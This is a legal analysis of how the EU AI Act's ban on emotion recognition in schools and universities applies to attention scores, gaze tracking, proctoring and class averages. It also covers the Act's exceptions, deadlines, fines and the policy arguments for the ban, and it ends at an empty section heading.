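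Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act. The legislators had in mind systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The exclusion is harder to apply in a classroom, because tired and bored students can look much the same. Software that interprets drooping eyelids as tiredness is outside the ban, but the ban applies if it interprets them as boredom. A supplier might therefore sell a boredom detector as a fatigue detector. Given the Commission's warning about attitudes, an authority would probably look at how the school uses the result.

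Detecting a visible expression or movement is also outside the ban, as long as nobody uses it to identify or infer an emotion. The European Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its news presenters smile at the camera. Concluding that a person is happy, or that a student is furious and about to become violent, is emotion recognition. This distinction is roughly the same as the one in psychology between measuring a facial movement and inferring what the person feels.

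It is less clear whether the ban applies when a person makes the inference. Suppose a school buys software that shows only "smiles per minute", without labelling anyone happy, and the head teacher reads the chart as a measure of enjoyment. Recital 18 exempts detected expressions unless they "are used for" inferring emotions, but it doesn't specify whether the software or a person has to do the inferring. The school's purpose might therefore be enough to bring the chart under the ban. On the other hand, Article 5 is about AI systems that infer emotions, and teachers interpret students' smiles all day. No court has settled the point, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also finds this part of the definition less than straightforward.

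### Faces, keystrokes and essays

The biometric data condition comes from Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses such data. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission applies the definition to the ban to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Recital 44 supports this reading, since the systems it criticises use biometric data. A court that followed the literal wording of Article 5(1)(f) could still apply the ban more widely, because that wording covers any AI system that infers emotions.

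The Commission reads the ban as covering software that infers emotions from how someone types, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, but not software that estimates the tone of a written text. A university could therefore use software to search students' forum posts for signs of frustration, but not to analyse the pauses between their keystrokes for the same purpose. If an EU university used the Moodle system that Gutiérrez and colleagues tested, the ban would cover its analysis of faces and voices but not its analysis of written work. The GDPR would still apply to all three.

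The ban does not cover asking students how they feel, because their answers are not biometric data. An EU school could use the part of Singapore's EmoSense platform that collects students' own reports, but not the part that reads their faces.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR because it omits the condition that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. For example, a program might measure how far a student's brow is lowered, keep only that measurement and discard the image. The measurement could not identify her among her classmates, so it would be ordinary personal data under the GDPR if the school stored it under her name. Under the AI Act it could still be biometric data, and a program that used it to label her angry would fall under the ban.

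The GDPR uses the term "biometric data" for data that organisations can use to recognise a person. The AI Act uses it more broadly because the Act also regulates software that sorts people into categories or infers their emotions, often without identifying them. If the AI Act had kept the GDPR's condition that the data can identify someone, a developer could have tried to avoid the ban by making its measurements too coarse to do so.

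The legislators weakened this difference in another recital. According to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, authorities should interpret biometric data in the AI Act "in light of" the GDPR's definition. A supplier could cite this to argue that identification still matters, but the counterargument seems stronger. The legislators left the identification condition out of the binding article, and the same recital lists recognising emotions separately from identifying people. Even if the supplier's argument succeeded, the ban might still cover software that analyses detailed images of faces, because those images can allow identification whether or not the software uses them for that.

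The Commission also counts voice, gait, heartbeat and the brain's electrical activity as sources of biometric data. The ban would therefore cover a wristband that infers a student's anxiety from her pulse.

### Which schools and courses

The European Commission interprets "education institutions" broadly. The term covers public and private institutions, including vocational schools and continuing training, for students of any age, whether teaching is online, in person or both. National authorities normally accredit or approve these institutions, and the Commission considers it a key feature that they may award a certificate.

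The ban also protects applicants. A university may not use emotion recognition in its admission tests, so it could not score applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in a video interview. According to EPALE, the EU's platform for adult education, the same applies to assessments for a certificate.

The ban does not cover someone learning a language at home with an app that reads emotions, but it does apply if an education institution requires its students to use the app, even if they use it at home. The difference is that a student who is required to use the app cannot stop without consequences for her course.

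The Commission does not discuss apps that a teacher recommends but does not require. If students who ignore the recommendation lose nothing, the case is close to private use. If the teacher sets homework that is much harder without the app, or checks who has used it, students may feel obliged to use it, and an authority could treat the recommendation as a requirement. It is also unclear whether commercial courses count as education institutions if they issue their own certificates but have no official accreditation.

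The Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk and allows it only under strict requirements. Organisations that use it must also tell people when it is being used on them. The language app would have to meet these rules even if nobody were required to use it.

The ban protects teachers as employees, so a classroom camera that inferred the emotions of both the teacher and the students would breach both its workplace and education parts. The workplace part also covers trainees and volunteers, including student teachers on placement. It would usually cover a company's internal training too, even if the company is not an education institution. Article 2(11) lets EU countries adopt rules more favourable to workers, and the Commission gives the example of a national law that removes the medical exception at work. The article applies only to workers, so it gives countries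 no basis for removing the exception for students.

### Medical and safety reasons

The Act allows emotion recognition in education only for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly in its 2025 Guidelines. The Commission repeats the rule in its updated guidelines on AI for schools, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

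The European Commission interprets the ban's exception for therapy as covering only medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Calling classroom software therapeutic doesn't exempt it. Using emotion recognition for general checks on students' wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with their studies is still banned, as is using it to detect burnout or depression in an education institution.

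The exclusion of depression is surprising, because elsewhere in the Guidelines the Commission lists detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition. The setting may explain the difference, since the Commission does not apply the ban to a doctor who uses such a system during an examination. Unlike a student who sees a doctor about her low mood, students whose university scans every face in the library for signs of depression have not asked for medical help. A university's own health service falls between these cases. Its argument for being outside the ban would be stronger the more closely its use of the system resembled an ordinary consultation that the student had requested.

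Helping a student with autism and making lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students are both accepted medical uses. The Commission explains in a footnote that such systems can help a student understand other people's emotions, so the software would often analyse the faces of classmates or teachers, who have no medical need for it. Classmates and teachers keep their rights under the GDPR, and the school would need a legal basis for processing their data. It is unclear whether an assistive app needs a CE mark, because the Commission mentions the mark only for therapeutic uses and not in the autism example.

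The ban's safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, so a university could not use it to justify emotion recognition for catching cheats in an exam. An employer may not measure boredom or stress, but the Commission makes an exception if a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, for instance near hazardous machines or chemicals. A vocational school might apply the same reasoning to a student using a circular saw, but it couldn't then use the data to grade her concentration.

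Even for a permitted medical or safety purpose, using the system has to be strictly necessary. The Commission expects limits on how long a school uses it, on whom and on what scale. A school cannot establish necessity by citing its own "needs". It has to ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and a prior written expert opinion could be one safeguard.

These conditions would be hard to meet with a camera system meant to prevent fights by detecting angry students. Preventing injury is a safety reason, and the Commission does not rule such a system out. But it would have to analyse every student all day to find a rare event. The calculation for rare events in the classroom tests also applies here, so most warnings would probably be false. Staff on duty in the corridor might be less intrusive. A school would have a better case for short-term use with one student who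 had a documented history of violence, but it would still have to show that the software worked.

### Acting classes and research

The European Commission allows emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect the trainee's evaluation or certification. An acting student could check whether software recognises the anger she is trying to portray, but her school could not use the software's score to decide whether she passes. The Commission also allows call centres to use emotion recognition for staff training, provided that the results are not shared with the human resources department and do not affect the employment relationship.

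Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so this permission is not in the text. The Commission seems to have derived it from the purpose of the ban, since a result that cannot affect a student's marks gives the school less power over her. Acting offers another possible justification, because a performed emotion may not be the student's own. A court could accept these arguments, or it could follow the text and reject them. A drama school that relied on the Guidelines could at least cite an official document in its defence.

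Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the chapter of the Act that contains the research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems specifically developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system before it reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

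A team that trains a boredom detector on stored recordings can rely on the exemption in Article 2(8). If the team runs the detector in an ordinary lesson to see how well it works, it is probably testing in real-world conditions, which that exemption doesn't cover. It might still rely on Article 2(6) if it built the system only for the study and nobody uses the results to teach or assess the students. A company that tests a future product in a school would find it harder to rely on Article 2(6), because it also has a commercial purpose.

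The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems outside the laboratory, which normally requires participants' informed consent. The European Union amended this procedure in 2026, but it still applies "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5", so a developer cannot use an approved test plan to try out a banned system on students.

If a psychology department buys a commercial emotion recognition program and runs it on student volunteers, the study could fall under the ban on a literal reading, even though the researchers have no influence over the volunteers' marks. The university is an education institution, and the research exemption in Article 2(6) does not seem to apply because the developer did not build the program only for research. The researchers could reply that the volunteers take part as research subjects and not as part of their education. This fits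 the purpose of the ban, but the researchers would be safer recruiting people who are not students or using software built for the study.

### Why consent makes no exception

Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for consent, whether from the student, her parents or the whole class. Another ban in Article 5 does depend on consent. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". When legislators added that ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, they left the ban on emotion recognition unchanged.

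Consent does not determine which uses the Commission permits. A drama student may use emotion recognition software because the results cannot affect her qualification, and a person learning a language at home may use an app that includes it because no institution is involved. An adult student who wants her university's tutoring program to read her face cannot have that feature, although she could use a similar program on her own outside the university.

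Consent still matters when an exception to the ban applies, because the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. In a footnote about permitted systems, the European Commission writes that employers and educators will need consent under data protection law. This is hard to reconcile with the decisions in which regulators rejected consent because of the school's or employer's power over the person consenting. At a minimum, a school that meets the medical exception still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to process the data.

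### Dates, fines and cases

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could not impose fines during the first six months. In 2026 the European Union confirmed this starting date but postponed other parts of the AI Act.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban began to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Authorities could begin to impose fines |
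| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force, with Article 5(1)(f) unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Strict requirements begin for emotion recognition that the Act allows as high-risk |

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the article on penalties, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures instead, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000. The 2026 amendments gave somewhat larger companies, which the Act calls small mid-caps, a similar concession for other breaches but not for prohibited practices. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a state school might face a lower maximum or no fine at all, though an authority could still order it to stop using the system.

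National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's own institutions. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an overview for the education technology sector, notes that affected people may complain to a market surveillance authority. A student would not have to prove that the software mislabelled her emotions, because the ban covers accurate labels too.

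Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for some providers, including companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. If such a company sold schools an assistant that rated students' moods, the AI Office would deal with the company, and the national authority would normally deal with the schools.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the ban began to apply, no authority had announced an enforcement action under Article 5, and it describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The lack of announced actions is weak evidence that schools comply, because many countries were slow to set up their authorities and a student may not know that a camera in her classroom analyses faces.

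The fines against Bocconi and eCampus came from a data protection authority applying the GDPR, so they do not show how anyone will interpret Article 5(1)(f). The Hungarian decision on Budapest Bank, also under the GDPR, is the nearest precedent on emotion analysis. If the bank analysed voices in the same way now, the ban would cover its analysis of employees, while its analysis of customers would be high-risk.

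## How the EU rules apply to gaze tracking and engagement scoring

Under the European Commission's 2025 Guidelines, a university in the EU may use eye-tracking software in an online exam to see where a candidate is looking, because the software tracks only the gaze point and does not infer emotions. If the university also used it to detect anxiety, the ban would apply. The ban also covers using an emotion recognition system to infer students' "interest and attention" in a lecture.

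Many products fall between these two examples. They turn gaze or head position into an attention score without claiming to detect any feeling, so the ban's effect on them depends on whether attention counts as an emotion.

### Is attention an emotion?

In ordinary language, concentration is not an emotion, since a student can concentrate while she is angry, amused or in no particular mood. The AI Act gives this view some support, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions and the 11 examples in Recital 18 are all feelings. A supplier could also argue that a ban with heavy fines should not extend beyond the ordinary meaning of its words.

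The supplier could also interpret the Commission's lecture example narrowly, since it concerns a school that uses "an emotion recognition AI system" to infer attention. Perhaps the Commission meant only software that first labels a face as bored or happy and then treats the label as a sign of attention. The ban would then not cover software that calculates an attention score directly from the angle of the head.

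Other passages in the European Commission's Guidelines make this interpretation harder to defend. Their list of uses of emotion recognition includes monitoring the "attention or engagement of learners". Employers would also hardly need the exception for monitoring concentration near dangerous machines if the ban did not cover measuring concentration.

The purpose of the ban also supports applying it to attention scores, because a record of when a student was paying attention is about as intrusive as a record of her mood. Teachers are likely to interpret a low attention score as boredom. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count both boredom and curiosity as emotions, and give the example of a smartwatch that tells its owner when she is curious or bored. The ban is therefore easier to apply to a score for interest than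 to a score for attention alone.

The same draft contains an example that helps the supplier a little. The Commission does not regard a car system that detects when a driver "loses focus" as emotion recognition, even though the system tracks facial expressions, eye closures and gaze. But the causes the Commission lists are drowsiness, falling asleep and sudden health issues, which are physical states. It does not discuss a driver who is awake but thinking about something else.

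A national authority would probably follow the Guidelines and treat an attention score as covered by the ban. The outcome in court is much less certain, because the Guidelines are not binding and the Commission calls its examples "merely indicative". A court would also have to weigh the Act's wording, which favours the supplier, against its purpose, which favours the student.

If attention counts as an emotion under the AI Act, a school may not score it from students' faces or eyes. If it does not, the Act's high-risk rules for emotion recognition do not apply either, and its high-risk rules for exam monitoring do not cover ordinary lessons. The school would then have to comply with the GDPR but would have few specific duties under the AI Act, unless the score counted towards marks or a teacher's appraisal.

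### From a gaze point to an attention score

The ban probably does not apply to a program that uses a student's webcam to estimate her gaze point and reports that her eyes were on the slide for 82% of a lecture. The program does use biometric data, because the Commission counts eye tracking as a source of biometric data, and Kupiec also thinks that data derived from gaze qualify. But it reports only where she looked, as the permitted exam software does.

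If the supplier labels the same number "attention: 82%", the program is reporting something about the student's mind, which gaze alone cannot establish. That output matches the Commission's example of a banned use.

Changing the label back to "eyes on slide" would not necessarily solve the problem. Kupiec argues that authorities should look at how a school relies on a system in its daily routine. If teachers took a low percentage for lack of interest and called the parents of every pupil who had one, the harmless label would offer little protection. A supplier would also gain little from selling the gaze tracker and the scoring program separately. The European Commission proposes to assess linked parts that serve a single purpose as one system when deciding whether it is high-risk, and an authority could apply the same reasoning to the ban.

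A program that evaluates the slide instead of the student is much safer. It could show the lecturer that most of the class never looked at a graph's legend, and keep no individual records. The lecturer could then move the legend without inferring what any student felt.

### Does the ban cover intentions?

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions". Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, and Recital 44 mention only emotions, but the European Commission applies the ban to both so that it matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. For example, the Commission permits a supermarket to use cameras to detect customers who are about to commit a robbery if it does not track its employees. This suggests that inferring that an employee is about to commit a robbery would breach the ban.

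The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the ban seems to leave out intentions. An emotion is a reaction to a situation, whereas an intention is about what someone will do next, and none of the examples in Recital 18 is an intention. The Act does not define "intention". If the ban included intentions, it might cover software that predicts from a student's face that she plans to drop out or is suicidal. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as including intentions.

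Kupiec agrees with the Dutch authority that the ban covers intentions. He writes that the wording of Article 5(1)(f) explicitly covers them, but in fact only the definition of an emotion recognition system does. He would apply the ban to exam software that claims to detect cheating from eye movements or slight facial movements if it attributes an aim to a candidate, such as "likely intent to glance off-screen".

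The Future of Privacy Forum has the better argument from the wording, because the legislators could have used a broader phrase in the ban but did not. The Commission's best reply is that the ban's biometric data condition comes from the same definition as the broader phrase. A court that used the definition to narrow the ban would need a reason not to use it to widen the ban too.

The Act's rules on exams limit how far Kupiec's view can apply. The Act classes software that detects prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk, so schools may use it under conditions. If every cheating flag based on gaze counted as an inferred intention, the ban would prohibit much of the software that those rules allow. His interpretation works better if it applies only when software infers a candidate's motive, not when it reports what she did.

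This dispute matters less than the one about attention, because software that infers intentions from biometric data meets the Act's definition of emotion recognition and would be high-risk even if the ban did not apply.

### Seven borderline cases

The verdicts in the table are for cases where a school or university in the EU uses the system and no medical or safety exception applies.

| System | Does the ban apply? | Certainty |
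|---|---|---|
| Heads-up rate for a lecture hall | No, if the software only counts heads | Fairly high |
| Engagement score for each student, based on video | Probably | Moderate |
| Class average with no named student | Yes, if the software first labels each student's emotions | Fairly high |
| Drowsiness alert | No | High |
| Cheating flag that implies intent | Possibly | Low |
| Meeting tool with emotion analysis as a side function | Yes, if the function is on and analyses faces or voices | Fairly high |
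| Boredom detection in a tutoring program that students must use | Yes, if it analyses faces, gaze, voice or typing rhythm | High |

The ban probably doesn't cover a heads-up rate like Nanjing University's, because the European Commission says software may detect head movements as long as nobody uses them to infer emotions. It is less clear whether the ban applies when software interprets the rate, as in the system that Xie and colleagues tested. Rating part of a lecture as attractive to students means inferring their interest, though as a group rather than individually.

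An individual engagement score is closer to the Commission's example of a banned use. An authority would probably treat ratings like those from EngageSense as inferences about interest and attention, but a court might decide that neither is an emotion. A system that reported only visible actions, such as raising a hand or writing, would be more likely to fall outside the ban. One based on clicks and submitted work would fall outside it because those are not biometric data.

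A supplier could defend a class average by pointing out that Article 5(1)(f) refers to the emotions of "a natural person". The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks that the Act's definition leaves groups out. The Commission accepts part of this argument, since it does not apply the ban to systems that measure the general noise and mood at an event without analysing individuals. But its 2026 draft classes concert cameras as emotion recognition if they screen individual faces, voices and movements to judge the audience's mood. The system that Nguyen and colleagues tested in Hanoi works similarly, because it labels each pupil's face before it calculates a score for the class. Even if the individual labels were deleted afterwards, the software would still have inferred them.

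It is less clear how the rules apply to a vision-language model that rates a picture of a whole classroom without analysing each face. The supplier could argue that the model infers nothing about any particular student. However, the model may still rely on individual faces internally, and in a tutorial with three students, an average reveals a good deal about each of them.

A drowsiness alert is the easiest case because the Act excludes fatigue from emotion recognition. The exclusion clearly applies only while the software looks for signs of sleep, such as closed eyes or a nodding head. If it also flagged students who were daydreaming, it would be measuring attention as well as fatigue.

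Whether the ban covers a cheating flag depends on what the flag reports. The Commission allows flags that describe a movement, such as "looked left for eight seconds". The ban applies to flags that describe an emotion, such as "nervous", and its exception for safety reasons does not cover fraud prevention. It is unclear whether "attempting to cheat" is banned, because the Commission says that the ban includes intentions, but its only stated reason for approving gaze tracking in exams was that the software does not infer emotions. A university can avoid the problem by having the software report the movement and a person judge the reason for it.

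A university might record seminars with a meeting tool that produces transcripts and also analyses the participants' emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that recognises emotions only as a secondary function. The European Commission's examples suggest that it does. In one, schools may use a system to detect students talking to each other by phone during an online lecture, but not if they also use it to detect interest or anxiety. In another, employers may not analyse voices and images from video calls to monitor the emotional tone of a team.

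The Commission makes an exception for incidental analysis. If a stadium uses cameras to find aggressive visitors, they will inevitably film some security staff too, but the ban does not apply because the system is not aimed at the staff. A university could not easily use this argument for a seminar, where the students are the people the tool is analysing. It could switch off the emotion function or limit the tool to analysing the words of the transcript. The hardest case is when the emotion function is on by default but nobody at the university looks at the results. The software would still be inferring emotions, so the university should not rely on having ignored the results as a defence.

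The rules are clearer for boredom detection in a tutoring program, because the Commission treats boredom as an emotion in both documents. If a school requires students to use the program, the ban covers detecting boredom from a webcam or typing rhythm. It does not cover offering a harder exercise after a run of careless answers.

Showing the result only to the student might not exempt a program from the ban. The Commission classes a mood-tracking smartwatch as emotion recognition even if only its owner sees the results. But Kupiec thinks that the ban applies only when the output can affect a learner's legal or factual situation. On his view, a program that suggested a break and kept no record might be lawful even in a school. The same reasoning would apply to a program that detects mind wandering from gaze and offers to repeat a passage, which is one of the more useful applications of the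 technology. A school could also argue that mind wandering is not an emotion. It would still take a legal risk by using such a program, because neither argument has any support in the text of the exceptions.

### High-risk rules when the ban does not apply

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Four of them matter most for the systems described here:

- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests
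- evaluating learning outcomes
- emotion recognition, where the ban does not apply
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour at work

The rule on tests covers most remote proctoring, including software that only tracks gaze. In schools, the rule on emotion recognition applies mainly to systems exempt from the ban, such as an app that helps an autistic student understand other people's emotions. The rule on work matters when a university uses students' behaviour to judge lecturers, as some Chinese universities do with the heads-up rate. In the EU, such a system would probably be high-risk because of its effect on lecturers, even if nobody used it to assess students.

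High-risk systems are lawful if the provider and the deployer meet their obligations. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. It has to design the system so that a person can understand and override its output. It also has to use training and test data that represent the people the system will monitor, which for a gaze tracker would have to include people who wear glasses.

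The school has to follow the system's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell students if it helps make decisions about them. Those staff need to know that many flags may be false and must be able to disregard them, so having someone click "confirm" is not enough.

Public universities, and private ones that provide a public service, must also assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

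### The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026

The Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. The table gives monitoring examples from their education chapter.

| Example | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proctoring software that uses face recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring | High-risk | It detects prohibited behaviour during a test |
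| Cameras that look for forbidden devices in an exam hall | High-risk | It detects prohibited behaviour during a test |
| Software that checks homework for plagiarism | Outside the rule on tests | Students did the work without supervision |
| Cameras that alert staff to bullying in corridors | Outside the rule on tests | No test is taking place |
| Software that checks a candidate's identity | Exempt | It performs a procedural task, and a person decides what to do |
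| AI that checks a human proctor's suspicion | Exempt | It improves on work that a person has already done |

The European Commission applies the rule on tests to analysis during the exam and to analysis of recordings afterwards. It defines tests as supervised assessments that lead to a grade or other evaluation, so a practice quiz would not count. Many proctoring companies leave the final decision to a person, but that alone would not take their software out of the high-risk category.

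The exemption for checking a proctor's suspicion is doubtful. In the Commission's example, a proctor notices that a candidate keeps looking away from the screen, and an AI system then reports whether her typing and mouse movements match known patterns of cheating. The Act does not allow this kind of exemption for systems that profile people, and the Italian data protection authority classed similar flags from Respondus as profiling in the Bocconi case. If the final guidelines keep the example, a company could avoid the high-risk rules by presenting its software as a second opinion.

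In its draft, the Commission applies the rule on evaluating learning outcomes only to assessments that count towards a grade, a qualification or some other decision about a student's path. It excludes tools that give feedback during a course, including "learning analytics platforms that track student engagement". It does not specify what data these platforms use, but the example makes most sense for platforms that count logins and completed exercises, because the ban would take precedence if they used cameras to infer interest.

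This approach is narrower than the wording of Annex III might suggest, because the Annex includes evaluations that schools use "to steer the learning process". A tutoring program that chooses a student's next lesson could fall under that phrase even if it never gives a grade. The European Commission's examples are clearer when the output affects grades. In one, a learning assistant that writes progress reports becomes high-risk if the teacher uses the reports to decide final marks. By the same logic, a system that counts how often each student looks up could become high-risk if its figures contribute to a participation mark, though the supplier might object that looking up is not a learning outcome.

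The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. As of early December, it does not appear to have published them. Like the draft, the final version will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to use it as their starting point.

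### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed that the rules take effect only after technical standards and other tools were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

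The delay was partly due to missing standards. Providers that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. They published one of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

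Until December 2027, a university can therefore use exam software without the risk controls, logs and oversight that the AI Act will require, though it must still comply with the GDPR. The Act's duty to tell people about emotion recognition was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the postponement for labelling AI-generated content does not extend to the Act's other transparency duties. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so a university whose exam software infers an intention to cheat from candidates' eyes may already have to inform them.

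A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design, Cuatrecasas explains. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools. A private university could keep using an old proctoring program after that date. However, exam software rarely stays the same for years, and a major redesign of how it detects cheating would probably bring it under the rules.

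## Arguments for and against the ban

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classed emotion recognition as high-risk only when police, migration, asylum or border authorities used it, and did not ban it. Wolters Kluwer traces the ban to amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, after data protection authorities and civil society groups had called for a general prohibition. Parliament's version covered police and border control as well as schools and workplaces, but the final Act kept the ban only for schools and workplaces.

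### Two arguments in one recital

The legislators justified the ban in Recital 44 with two arguments. One is about error:

- The software often misjudges what a student feels.
- It misjudges some groups more often than others, because people express emotions differently.
- Schools treat students differently because of the results.
- Some students are therefore worse off because of the group they belong to.

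The text the European Commission publishes covers the first two premises but not the third, which matters because a label that nobody acts on treats no one unfairly. Research on facial expressions supports the first premise well. The second is harder to establish for students. The legislators mention that expressions vary "even within a single individual", but that kind of variation causes errors for everybody, which is not discrimination. EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, cites better evidence in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), from research on race in which software linked Black faces to negative emotions more often than white faces with identical expressions.

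Even if all the premises of the argument for a ban are true, they do not obviously justify one. If the problem is that the software makes errors, legislators could require developers to test it on every group and let schools use it once it passed, which is roughly how the AI Act treats high-risk systems.

The other argument is about power:

- A student normally decides whom she tells about her feelings.
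- The software reports them without her deciding anything.
- The school sets her marks and can discipline her, and she cannot skip its lessons to avoid the camera.
- The school therefore gains knowledge that it could use against her and that she cannot withhold.

By this argument, a school should not read students' emotions even when it reads them correctly. Recital 44 is more cautious because its reasoning depends on a bad consequence. The legislators wrote that the imbalance of power, combined with the intrusiveness of the systems, "could lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment". Kupiec makes the stronger claim that the practice is wrong in itself. He thinks it undermines students' dignity and makes them more dependent on the institution. He adds that Recital 44 explicitly notes this concern, but the recital mentions neither dignity nor dependency.

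### A camera that is always right

If a classroom camera always correctly identified what each student feels, from every seat and for every group, including autistic students, the argument for the ban based on errors would fail because its first premise would be false. A school could even claim to treat its students more equally than before.

The argument from power would still hold if the software were perfectly accurate, and its conclusion would be more worrying. A student who despises her teacher's political remarks, or who is frightened of the boy beside her, can hide it from today's software or deny what it reports. With perfect software, her denial would carry no weight. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) finds that existing ethical frameworks mostly deal with questions such as who protects emotion data and where organisations may use emotion recognition, rather than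 who has the final say over what an emotion means.

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) distinguishes two dangers. On the "error pathway", an institution relies on a wrong inference. On the "success pathway", the inference is accurate enough to expose a secret or reveal a weakness that someone can exploit. More accurate software reduces the first danger but can increase the second.

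One version of the argument from error applies even to systems that identify emotions correctly. As EPIC points out, knowing what a student feels is different from knowing why. A camera may correctly detect that a student is bored, but her teacher may still be wrong to mark her down for lack of interest if she learned the topic last year.

The argument from power also depends on who sees the labels. If the perfect camera showed them only to the student and kept no record, the school would learn nothing it could use against her, and the argument would be much weaker.

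Some commentators have criticised the EU for basing the ban too heavily on the weakness of the science, because that reason could disappear once developers fix the technical flaws. Kupiec replies that the ban rests mainly on the imbalance of power between institutions and individuals, and that "even the most accurate systems would not change this". The imbalance of power is the better foundation. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, so if the ban depended on error rates, a supplier could ask for its repeal whenever a new model did well on a test.

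But accuracy still matters on Kupiec's view. A perfectly accurate camera would also be more useful, because it could find confused students whom everyone else had missed. Those who defend the ban on grounds of power would have to show that the camera's harms outweighed this larger benefit. They would also have to explain why schools may compel students to sit exams and write essays, which reveal much about them. A plausible answer is that a student can choose what to put in an essay, but her face may reveal something she wanted to keep private.

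The weak science behind emotion recognition also complicates the wording of the Act. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that emotion recognition "survives its own debunking", since the legislators doubted its scientific basis and then used it as a legal category. The paper suggests the term "biometric pattern classification" instead. A supplier might argue that the ban does not apply to its product because the product cannot recognise emotions. That argument should fail, because the Act defines these systems by their purpose. EPIC nevertheless asked the Dutch regulator to confirm that the ban applies whether or not a system succeeds in recognising emotions.

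### Teachers already read faces

Opponents of the ban can point out that teachers read students' faces all day, but less accurately in the back row, a problem Alwyn Lee raises in his case for EmoSense. They might argue that if unequal treatment is the concern, a school would be fairer if it replaced the teacher's uneven observation with a camera that covered every seat.

This comparison does not favour today's cameras, which also have trouble with the back row. It would favour a perfect camera, and opponents would then have to rely on the argument from power. A teacher's impression usually fades by the next lesson, and the student can correct it by answering a question. A camera that checks each student once a minute, in five 45-minute lessons a day for 190 school days, produces about 43,000 labels per student per year. The school can store them, rank students by them and pass them on. Horiuchi's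 proposed rules also apply only to judgements produced by technology, not to people's unaided interpretations.

The difference between software and a teacher reading students' expressions is one of scale and permanence. But a teacher who writes "shows no interest" in a student's report because of a facial expression can do similar harm, and the ban does not prevent it.

### Feedback on a whole class

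Opponents of the ban can argue that neither argument in Recital 44 is a good reason to forbid measuring a class average. Errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average, and an average gives the school no power over any one student. A lecturer who learned that most of her audience was lost after the third slide could rewrite that slide without making any student worse off. Horiuchi would exempt aggregate research results if nobody could link them to individuals or use them to act on individuals.

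Probably the hardest objection to answer is that the ban also covers systems that report only a class average. One reply is that most systems have to label each student before they can calculate an average, so students must trust the school to discard the individual labels, with no practical way to check. The average can also be used to control the lecturer, as some Chinese lecturers fear will happen with the heads-up rate, the share of students looking up. But a system that calculated the average inside the camera and could not send out anything else would avoid much of this, and the main reason left to ban it would be the convenience of a clear rule.

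The lecturer also loses less than the objection suggests, because the ban still allows her to ask students for anonymous answers to a question about the third slide. Their answers measure confusion more directly than their faces do. Researchers have not yet shown that reading faces improves learning more than asking does.

### Assistive tools and research

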